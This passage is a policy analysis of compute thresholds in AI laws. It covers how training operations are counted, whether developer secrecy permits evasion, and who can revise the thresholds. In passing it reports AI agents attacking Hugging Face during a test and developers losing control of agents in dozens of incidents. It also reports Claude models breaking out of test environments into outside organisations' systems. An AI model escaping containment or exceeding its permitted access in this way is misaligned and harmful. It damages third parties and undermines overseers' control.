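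Equal counting is simple, but it lets the number format affect how quickly a company reaches a threshold. A cluster that performs 6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days with 16-bit numbers could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 in the same time with 8-bit numbers. The company would pay for the same chips and electricity in both cases but exceed the state thresholds only with 8-bit arithmetic. The Forum defends equal counting by arguing that capability depends mainly on the total number of operations.

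Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the computation per token from six operations per parameter to eight. For the company in the worked example, pre-training would rise from 7 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^25 operations, and adding reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.13 × 10^26, above the threshold even without synthetic data.

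The Commission and the Forum exclude these repeated operations because they do not make the model more capable. That seems right if compute is meant to indicate capability, though Casper and colleagues see another opportunity to lower the total. The exclusion also means a developer can't take its total directly from a log of everything its chips did. Unless it subtracts the repeated operations, its count could be a third too high. That error would be 25% of the reported figure, which is within the Commission's 30% margin if the rest of the estimate is exact.

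### Successive versions and changes by other companies

AI companies often release several versions of a model built on the same pre-training run. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of that run as development of one model, including work done after release. A provider that spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on the first release and another 10^24 on turning that release into a second version has spent 1.05 × 10^25 in total. The model therefore crosses the EU threshold with the second version.

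Suppose the provider instead builds the second version from the base model rather than from the first release. The two versions take 9.5 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations, so neither exceeds the threshold alone. The Commission's broad definition of a model suggests adding both updates to the base model's compute, which again gives 1.05 × 10^25. But its general rule counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and neither update contributed to the other version. The state laws more clearly support separate totals, because they count changes to a "preceding" model.

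The Frontier Model Forum is more concerned with the burden of reporting. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the one with the best benchmark scores in a fixed period, such as six months. This would avoid repetitive tests, but that variant is not necessarily the most dangerous. The Forum would also let developers report other variants if they choose.

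Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the cut-off would be about 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission uses a ratio because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider also takes on the duties for such models.

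This rule requires a company to know another company's training compute. If the original developer has not shared the figure and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If Meta had kept Llama's figures secret, a modifier unable to estimate them would have taken on a provider's legal duties at about a quarter of the compute the normal rule requires.

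California's definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it has no one-third rule. A start-up that makes small changes to an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations therefore appears to fall outside the law, even though the model is above the 10^26 threshold. The same wording may leave a gap if one company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25, since neither has used 10^26 itself.

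The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so it could cover two companies that plan such a project together. An amendment would also have made an unaffiliated party that modifies a model responsible for its own version if that party met the definition of a frontier developer, but the Senate-passed version omits that wording.

### Reading a published total

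A published total is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains what it counted. A statement that a model used fewer than 10^26 operations, like the one Anthropic's co-founder made about most of the Claude models of 2026, could be true for pre-training but false for the total that SB 53 requires. For example, a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Two companies could also report 9 × 10^25 for models that used very different amounts of compute, if only one counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

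Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that gives the compute for each activity, the calculation behind it and the reasons for any exclusion. With separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, a regulator could calculate the total under any of these rules. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would be a burden and could expose sensitive information. The risk of exposure is a reason to give the reports to a regulator in confidence.

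Separate figures for pre-training and post-training would also help regulators interpret a total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that the sum of the two may become a steadily worse guide to capability if post-training keeps yielding more capability per operation. A model with 5 × 10^25 operations of each could then be more capable than one with 10^26 operations of pre-training alone, although the totals are equal.

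## Whether secrecy lets developers keep models below a threshold

Suppose three companies each say that their newest model used fewer than 10^26 operations, and none of them publishes a total. Company A's model used 2 × 10^26, so its statement is false. Company B's total is 9 × 10^25 without the compute used to generate synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it, and the company chose the lower count. Company C's model used 4 × 10^25 by the broadest proposed count.

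Outsiders cannot tell the three companies' statements apart, but only A and B benefit from secrecy. If all three opened their records, outsiders would see that A had broken the law, and B would have to defend its counting method. C would have nothing to answer for, and anyone who had assumed that its model was above the threshold would have overestimated the compute it needed. An investigation could catch A, and a clearer counting rule could settle B's case. To cover C's model, lawmakers would have to change the threshold or stop relying on it.

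### The argument that secrecy permits evasion

The argument has four premises:

1. Only the developer knows how much compute it used.
2. The developer does not have to publish the figure.
3. Outside estimates are too imprecise to prove the developer wrong.
4. The developer gains by staying below the threshold.

If all four are true, a developer can understate its total, or stay silent, with little fear of contradiction.

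The second premise is true of the EU and all three states. The third is mostly true for models near a threshold, since outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three even when the evidence is good. Newer data doesn't help much. Kaplan says AI companies rarely share their pre-training loss and points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which the state laws count.

Still, an official needs much less certainty to request a developer's records than to prove a violation. A speculative estimate of 7 × 10^25 leaves a 43% chance that the model is above 10^26, which would not persuade a court but is a good reason to request the records. The argument that secrecy lets developers keep models below a threshold therefore depends mainly on whether officials can get those records and on how much a developer would gain by hiding the true figure.

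Secrecy alone is weak evidence of evasion, because it began before there was any threshold to evade. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, seven months before President Biden's executive order. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy that would apply to training compute even if no law mentioned it. In November 2026, METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing its models, based partly on confidential company data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the review's many redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own work.

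### What EU officials can find out

In the EU, regulators have a legal right to see training compute figures that developers don't publish. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used for training, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This duty applies well below 10^25 operations, so a provider that says its model poses no systemic risk must still have a compute figure on file, unless it qualifies for the exemption for open-source models.

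A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials should receive a figure or an estimate without having to ask.

If a provider doesn't report a model, the Commission can still classify it after learning of it. The Act also lets a scientific panel of outside experts send the AI Office, which it advises, a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. An outside estimate could prompt such an alert even if it is too rough to prove that the model meets those conditions, and the Commission could then demand documents or evaluate the model directly.

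Company B would also find it harder to keep its model below the threshold in the EU than in California, because the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Officials who read B's record of its counting method could see what the company had left out.

These powers do not guarantee an accurate count, because the documentation comes from the developer and officials would need cloud bills or records of chip use to check it. Under the Act, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held that power for only four months.

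EU law also lets a provider avoid systemic-risk classification for a model above the 10^25 threshold by arguing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. To succeed, the provider has to give the Commission evidence about what the model can do, so withholding information weakens its case. The public might never learn that the provider had made the argument.

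The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The list will omit a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations if its provider successfully contested the presumption, and it can include a model below the threshold if the Commission designated it on other grounds, so it will not show exactly which models exceed the threshold. It would still help outsiders catch an undeclared model. If most leading companies' flagship models were listed and one company's was not, that company would probably be asked why.

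### What state officials can find out

California lets each company make the first decision about whether SB 53 covers it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises businesses to conduct their own "threshold analysis" of whether the law applies to them. No state official has to approve the result, and a company that decides it is not covered does not have to tell anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and giving government bodies the means to verify what they claim. Neither the trust nor the verification works for a company that never identifies itself as covered.

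A large frontier developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. Developers could therefore use this existing channel to report training compute privately, but the statute does not require them to.

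The Attorney General can get much more through an investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a case about undisclosed testing incidents rather than training compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, officials learned within seven weeks of the subpoena about at least three times as many incidents as OpenAI had made public.

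The same method could produce a total for training compute, but the OpenAI investigation followed an attack that was already public. Undercounting a training run's compute causes no visible harm, so the Attorney General would need some other reason to investigate.

An employee could provide one, since training totals are hard to hide from the engineers who run the chips and the finance staff who pay for them. But SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the people who know the compute total may have other jobs. California's general whistleblower law would protect them if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. That belief would be easier to justify if the total were false than if it were arguable, like Company B's.

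California's whistleblower protection has other gaps. In November 2026, the governor's expert panel recommended extending it to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. CSIS finds no whistleblower protections in New York's RAISE Act, although employees there may have rights under general labour law.

Cloud companies could also confirm a total, at least for developers that rent their chips. CSIS notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers. SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. A cloud company might have records showing that a customer's total was wrong, but California's law does not require it to check the total against them.

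Audits help in a narrower set of cases. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 from SB 53. Illinois will require audits, but only of large frontier developers. An auditor might notice that a covered company had miscounted the training compute for its second model, but wouldn't visit a company that had wrongly decided that none of its models was above the threshold.

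Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The governor's panel suggested the state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes independent verification through all stages of training, which would let an outsider see the compute count as it grows.

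### What a developer gains by staying below

The fourth premise depends on what the law requires and on the penalty for ignoring it. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can also be fined for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

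Suppose a company could save 2 million dollars or euros a year by falsely treating its only frontier model as below the threshold. On purely financial grounds, it should comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, is more than 2 million. In California, the company might be charged with six violations for publishing no framework, omitting one transparency report and skipping four quarterly risk summaries. The maximum fine would be $6 million, so the chance of being caught would have to be above one in three for compliance to make financial sense. In the EU, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, so a 1% chance would be more than enough.

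The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, lawsuits under other laws and the possibility of a fine well below the maximum. But it shows that California has to rely more on detection than the EU does, although California's officials have less information.

The gain also depends on what else the company has trained. Once one model above 10^26 has made a company a large frontier developer, it must have a published risk framework, however small its next model is. Keeping the next model below the threshold avoids only the work for that model. A company that keeps every model below 10^26 avoids the framework, the filings, the Illinois audit and a place on New York's public list. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore strongest for a company approaching it for the first time.

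A company can also avoid the law honestly, by making its training run smaller. Jared Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute:

Loss ∝ compute^−0.05

A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could get under a 10^26 threshold by cutting the run 10%, to 9.9 × 10^25. The model's loss would rise by about 0.5% (a factor of (1/0.9)^0.05), which few customers would notice. Cutting a run from 5 × 10^26 to just below 10^26 would raise the loss by about 8%, similar to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's curve. This comparison is rough, because the two measurements use different text and training methods have changed since 2020. Still, it suggests that a threshold could lead developers planning slightly larger runs to stop just short of it, but that few would give up a much larger run to avoid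 a short transparency report.

At least in public, large developers have not tried to get out of SB 53. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed that developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls this only a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented state rules without naming SB 53. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company had reasons to look cooperative. The proposal also keeps the term "frontier models", so a model below 10^26 operations would still be exempt unless the definition changes.

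### McCandlish's statement about the Claude models of 2026

In early December 2026, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, some of them considerably fewer. He said that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier. He did not give totals for individual models or explain how Anthropic had counted operations. He said that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

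If the statement is accurate, most of these models are like Company C's. Outsiders had reason to expect larger models, since Epoch AI had tentatively estimated in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the industry trend suggested far larger training runs by the end of 2026. Someone who used that trend to decide which Claude models SB 53 covered would have been wrong about most of them, even if Anthropic had followed the law.

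Because the counting method is not stated, a case like Company B's remains possible. A model just below the threshold on pre-training alone could be above it once later training is added. The method is less likely to matter for the models that McCandlish described as using considerably less. If Anthropic counted only pre-training and a model used 3 × 10^25 operations, the omitted work would have to use more than 2.3 times as many operations as pre-training to bring the total above 10^26.

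The statement could also be false, since nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed it, but there are reasons to believe it. A company that was hiding models from the law would gain little by announcing that most of them were exempt, and Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25. It has also filed for a public share offering, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, so a false public statement about which rules apply to its products could expose it to claims from investors.

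These reasons are not conclusive, because a lower threshold would add little work for Anthropic if it already does most of what the law requires, and would also bind competitors that may do less. The statement is best treated as a credible claim by an interested party with direct knowledge. An outside reviewer could test it without publishing the totals. METR has already worked with unreleased benchmark scores and staff interviews at Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company.

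McCandlish's remark about rivals means that his statement doesn't cover OpenAI, Google or xAI. The remark also weakens the common assumption that people in the industry know roughly how much compute their competitors use. A leading developer can check its own models against the threshold but apparently can't tell a regulator how many of its competitors' models are above it.

### Which duties the smaller Claude models escape

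The table shows the duties of a large frontier developer that offers its models in both California and the EU and has trained at least one other model above 10^26 operations.

| Duty | Model above 10^26 | Model between 10^25 and 10^26 | Model below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: published risk framework | Must cover the model | Need not cover it | Need not cover it |
| California: transparency report at release | Required | Not required | Not required |
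| California: summaries of risk from internal use | Required | Not required | Not required |
| California: reports of critical safety incidents | Required | Not required | Not required |
| EU: risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Required unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Required unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Required only if the Commission designates the model |
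| EU: documentation of training compute | Required | Required | Required, except for some open-source models |

A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore not be subject to California's duties for individual models, but it would be subject to all the European ones. McCandlish gave no lower limit, so some of the models that used considerably less may also be below the EU threshold.

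The most important gap could be in SB 53's incident-reporting rule. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken out of test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. If a model trained with less than 10^26 operations did this and people died as a result, SB 53 would not require a report to the state's emergency office, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident refers to frontier models. Other laws might apply.

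Anthropic's voluntary policies reach further than California's law. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as keeping the company's ASL-3 safeguards, its stricter security and misuse protections, in place across its models. The policy also promises a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from the company's systems. Neither commitment depends on a model's training compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the company's extensive reports and model cards in its defence. This suggests that Anthropic applied its main safety documents to models below 10^26 operations, although nobody can check this for each model without knowing which models were below that threshold.

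A voluntary policy is weaker protection than a legal duty, even when it covers more models. thezvi stresses that Anthropic can change its scaling policy at any time and that the arrangement depends on trust. Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised as weaker than the scaling policy. He says it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. SB 53 makes a large developer liable for breaking the framework it publishes under the Act. If Calvin is right, the legally enforceable framework requires less of Anthropic than the voluntary scaling policy does, and it need not cover most of the year's Claude models.

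### No known dispute over a compute count

As of early December 2026, the public record contains no case of a developer contesting its coverage under any of these laws by disputing how much compute it used. It also contains no case of a provider telling the Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses no systemic risk, or of a state accusing a company of undercounting its compute.

The Hugging Face attack came closest to testing SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. "Threshold" here seems to mean the seriousness of the incident, since SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. There is no sign that the size of OpenAI's models affected the decision. If it had been the issue, outsiders would have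 had little basis for estimating the compute of one of the models, which was an internal prototype.

Bonta's lawsuit does not test the compute definition either. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which apply to a company regardless of how large its models are. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It did not argue that its models were too small for the state to regulate.

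The lack of disputes is only weak evidence that developers count honestly. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. A disagreement with the Commission could also stay confidential. In California, a developer that thinks its model is below the threshold doesn't have to file a form and receives no decision it could appeal, so a dispute can begin only after an official finds a reason to question its count.

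## How thresholds are revised and on what evidence

Politicians, companies and government advisers spent much of 2026 arguing over where the thresholds should be, though developers have not publicly disputed their compute counts. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the threshold and can require developers to provide the training compute totals it would need to choose a new one. In the three American states, changing the threshold takes a new law, and developers do not have to give the legislature their totals.

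### Who can change each threshold

| Law | Who changes the figure | Procedure | Access to developers' totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block | Can demand them |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | Yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology, then a bill | Voluntary submissions only |
| New York RAISE Act | Legislature | Bill | Not a listed item in filings, but a state office may ask large developers for more information |
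| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature | Bill | No known filing, but auditors may see them from 2028 |

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Its examples of developments that might require a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power granted in legislation.

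Before adopting a delegated act to change the threshold, the Commission consults experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period to six. Blocking the act takes a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect without a vote. Bertuzzi reported on 9 April 2026 that the EU's threshold was out of date. A delegated act adopted that day could have applied by mid-July, before the Commission's power to fine providers began on 2 August.

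Providers must document training compute even for models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the Commission could compare models on both sides of it. Its records may have gaps because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders could not check the comparison because the documentation is confidential.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature can ignore. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department's yearly report covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could therefore propose a new compute figure, a new revenue figure or both. A bill that the governor signs in the autumn normally takes effect the following January, as SB 53 did. An urgency bill can take effect immediately but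 needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

On the normal timetable, a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would become law on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be five times as large by then. If training methods also became 2.5 times as efficient, a capability that needed 10^26 operations when the department wrote its report would need only 4 × 10^25. The threshold could therefore cover more than just the largest runs and still miss models with the capabilities the department was worried about.

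New York moved faster, replacing the RAISE Act's definitions about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original. But she and the legislature had agreed on the changes in advance, so a contested revision would probably take longer. In Illinois, a bill that passes after 31 May can't take effect before June of the next year unless three-fifths of each chamber agree to an earlier date. Changing the threshold in one state also wouldn't change it in the others. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be a frontier model there but not in New York or Illinois.

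California will soon also have evidence from safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the incidents it has reviewed. But SB 53 requires incident reports only for models above 10^26 operations, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models. The state will therefore have the least evidence about models just below the threshold, the ones it would need to know about when deciding whether to lower it.

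### The power California took away from its Attorney General

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have let the Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds by regulation, without a new law. If the agency had not acted by 1 January 2027, the original figures would have stayed in force until it did. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the bill would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year without any decision by the agency.

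The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft defined "large developer" in two stages. Until the end of 2026, the term would have covered anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, with yearly updates. The 10^26 figure would have remained in force until the first regulation.

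The Attorney General would have had to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, the views of academics, companies and open-source developers, and how easily a company could tell whether the law covered it. The Department of Technology now uses much the same criteria.

The draft also limited which developers the Attorney General could add, because the definition had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If he found that a poorer company, or one well behind the frontier, might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. He could probably have lowered the compute figure to keep covering a leading company that trained smaller models, but he could not have used the power to regulate a start-up with a dangerous model and little money.

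By September 2025, legislators had removed the rulemaking power and given the Department of Technology an advisory role. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended, but the committee does not record which of them objected to the power.

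The change also separated the job of reviewing the threshold from the power to investigate companies. Without the change, the Attorney General might have used what he learned from a subpoena, such as the one he sent OpenAI, to inform a new definition.

### The European dispute over an update

Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. He called the threshold outdated because it reflected the technology of 2023 and tens of models were about to pass it. These reasons suggest that the experts and governments wanted a higher figure, though some of the experts may have wanted a lower one or a different test.

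The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act mainly by postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and simplifying documentation for smaller companies. There is no sign that it changed Article 51, and by early December there was no public sign of a delegated act on the threshold.

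Article 51 requires the Commission to change the compute threshold "when necessary" but sets no date, so the Commission can put off a decision without missing a deadline. The Omnibus, by contrast, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on how the rules for high-risk AI overlap with product-safety law.

Even with complete records, the Commission would have to decide what the threshold is for. The table shows how three possible aims would affect the 10^25 figure of late 2023, assuming that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for three years.

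| Aim of the revision | Calculation | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the capabilities that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 | 10^25 divided by 2.5 three times | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Stay at half the compute of the largest known run | Half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Stay at half the compute of a leading model that used 9 × 10^25 | Half of 9 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The highest result is almost 400 times the lowest. Whether the threshold should track a fixed level of capability or the current frontier is a policy decision that compute figures can't settle. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests tracking the frontier, but the examples in Article 51 support different changes to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute. More efficient hardware lets more companies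 afford a training run of a given size, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to spare small developers.

A threshold meant to follow the frontier depends on which models are leading and how much compute they used. A Commission that relied on public estimates might take Grok 4 as its reference and set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26. If McCandlish's statement is accurate, that would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but it would have to justify each designation. It can avoid this mistake by asking providers for their totals before it chooses a figure.

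Bertuzzi also describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Suppose a company plans a six-month training run of 8 × 10^24 operations to stay below the current threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 halfway through, the company would face new duties for a model it could no longer redesign cheaply. Raising the threshold doesn't cause this problem, since it only removes duties. Companies would get some warning of a change because the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, but that is shorter than the training run in this example.

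### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that US federal law cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill represents the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June.

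Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated those ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. His statement appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which is much more critical of the draft.

Much of the press coverage concerned a different threshold, the one for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The compute figure would instead determine which models the bill treats as frontier models.

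Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates criticised the bill's test for blocking a model, its lack of standards for independent evaluators and its plan to override some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The best-known objection to the compute figure came from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who thought the bill would cover too many companies.

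In a post on 17 October, Sacks asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but argued that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a longer outline for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the rules would impose costs on small developers that large companies could absorb more easily. He put the proposed threshold at about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations he associated with leading models.

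Sacks has a point about the long run if compute is the only test. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a 10^25 run that cost about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 and less than $2 million in late 2028. Many start-ups could afford that. But in mid-2025, only 12 developers had a model on Epoch AI's list above 10^25, far fewer than "most of Silicon Valley".

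A revenue test would address much of the objection. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. A law based only on compute would cover it, but one that also required $500 million in revenue, the minimum for California's heavier duties, would not. Both laws would cover OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks's own condition, that the rules should apply only to frontier companies, also suggests considering both the company and the model.

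Anthropic's proposal targets large developers, which implies some test of size, such as a revenue minimum. Press coverage of the October draft does not mention a revenue minimum, so it is unclear whether the draft had one. California counts the revenue of affiliates, so under a similar federal test, a start-up that belonged to a large company would not be exempt. A start-up would also lose its exemption if its revenue grew past $500 million.

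The burden on small developers also depends on the duties imposed. Filing a notice with the government would take a company little effort, but Amodei's outline goes much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments before training, independent evaluators with employee-like access, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Even two resident evaluators would be a substantial burden for a start-up with 30 employees. Lawmakers have a stronger reason to exempt small companies from duties this heavy than from a reporting rule.

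### How far apart the two sides' figures were

Sacks's figure for leading models was more than ten times what McCandlish reported a few days later for most of the year's Claude models. Estimates from public data differ just as widely.

| Figure | Training compute | Multiple of Anthropic's proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| McCandlish, for most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Less than 10 |
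| Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | About 50 |
| Sacks, for leading models | About 10^27 | About 100 |
| Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 3 to December 2026 | 8.8 × 10^27 | About 880 |

McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. McCandlish said "most", so a Claude model could still have been trained with 10^27 operations, and he was not describing other companies' models. Sacks may have meant the largest runs in the industry, including some that developers have not disclosed. EconoTimes gives no source for his figure, but it is plausible for the largest runs of 2026. It is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and many such estimates have a margin of error well above a factor of two.

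The two figures still support different policies. If every leading model used about 10^27 operations, Congress could set the threshold at 10^26, as the states did, and cover them all with a roughly tenfold margin. Lowering it to 10^25 would then add only models well behind the frontier, as Sacks fears. But if some Claude models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, as McCandlish said, a 10^26 threshold would miss them, and Congress would need a lower one to cover them by compute.

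A legislator can't settle this from public data. Anthropic could release training compute totals for its own models, which would show how far they fall below 10^26, but not where its competitors' models stand. Congress could also ask the leading companies for confidential totals before choosing a figure. It could use those totals to check both Sacks's number and McCandlish's, and they would be more useful than another estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

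Lawmakers would also have to decide who could change a federal threshold later. The main competitor to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, one early critic disliked the bill because the regulator could change its thresholds, and worried about what a hostile official could do to open-source developers. The critic got this reading by asking an AI model, so it is weak evidence about the bill, but it shows why a power to revise thresholds attracts opposition. A fixed threshold would avoid exposing companies to a future official's judgement, but it would become outdated.

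Both federal proposals would override some state laws. If either passed in that form, California's yearly review might continue, but a new state figure would have less effect.

### California's November 2026 report

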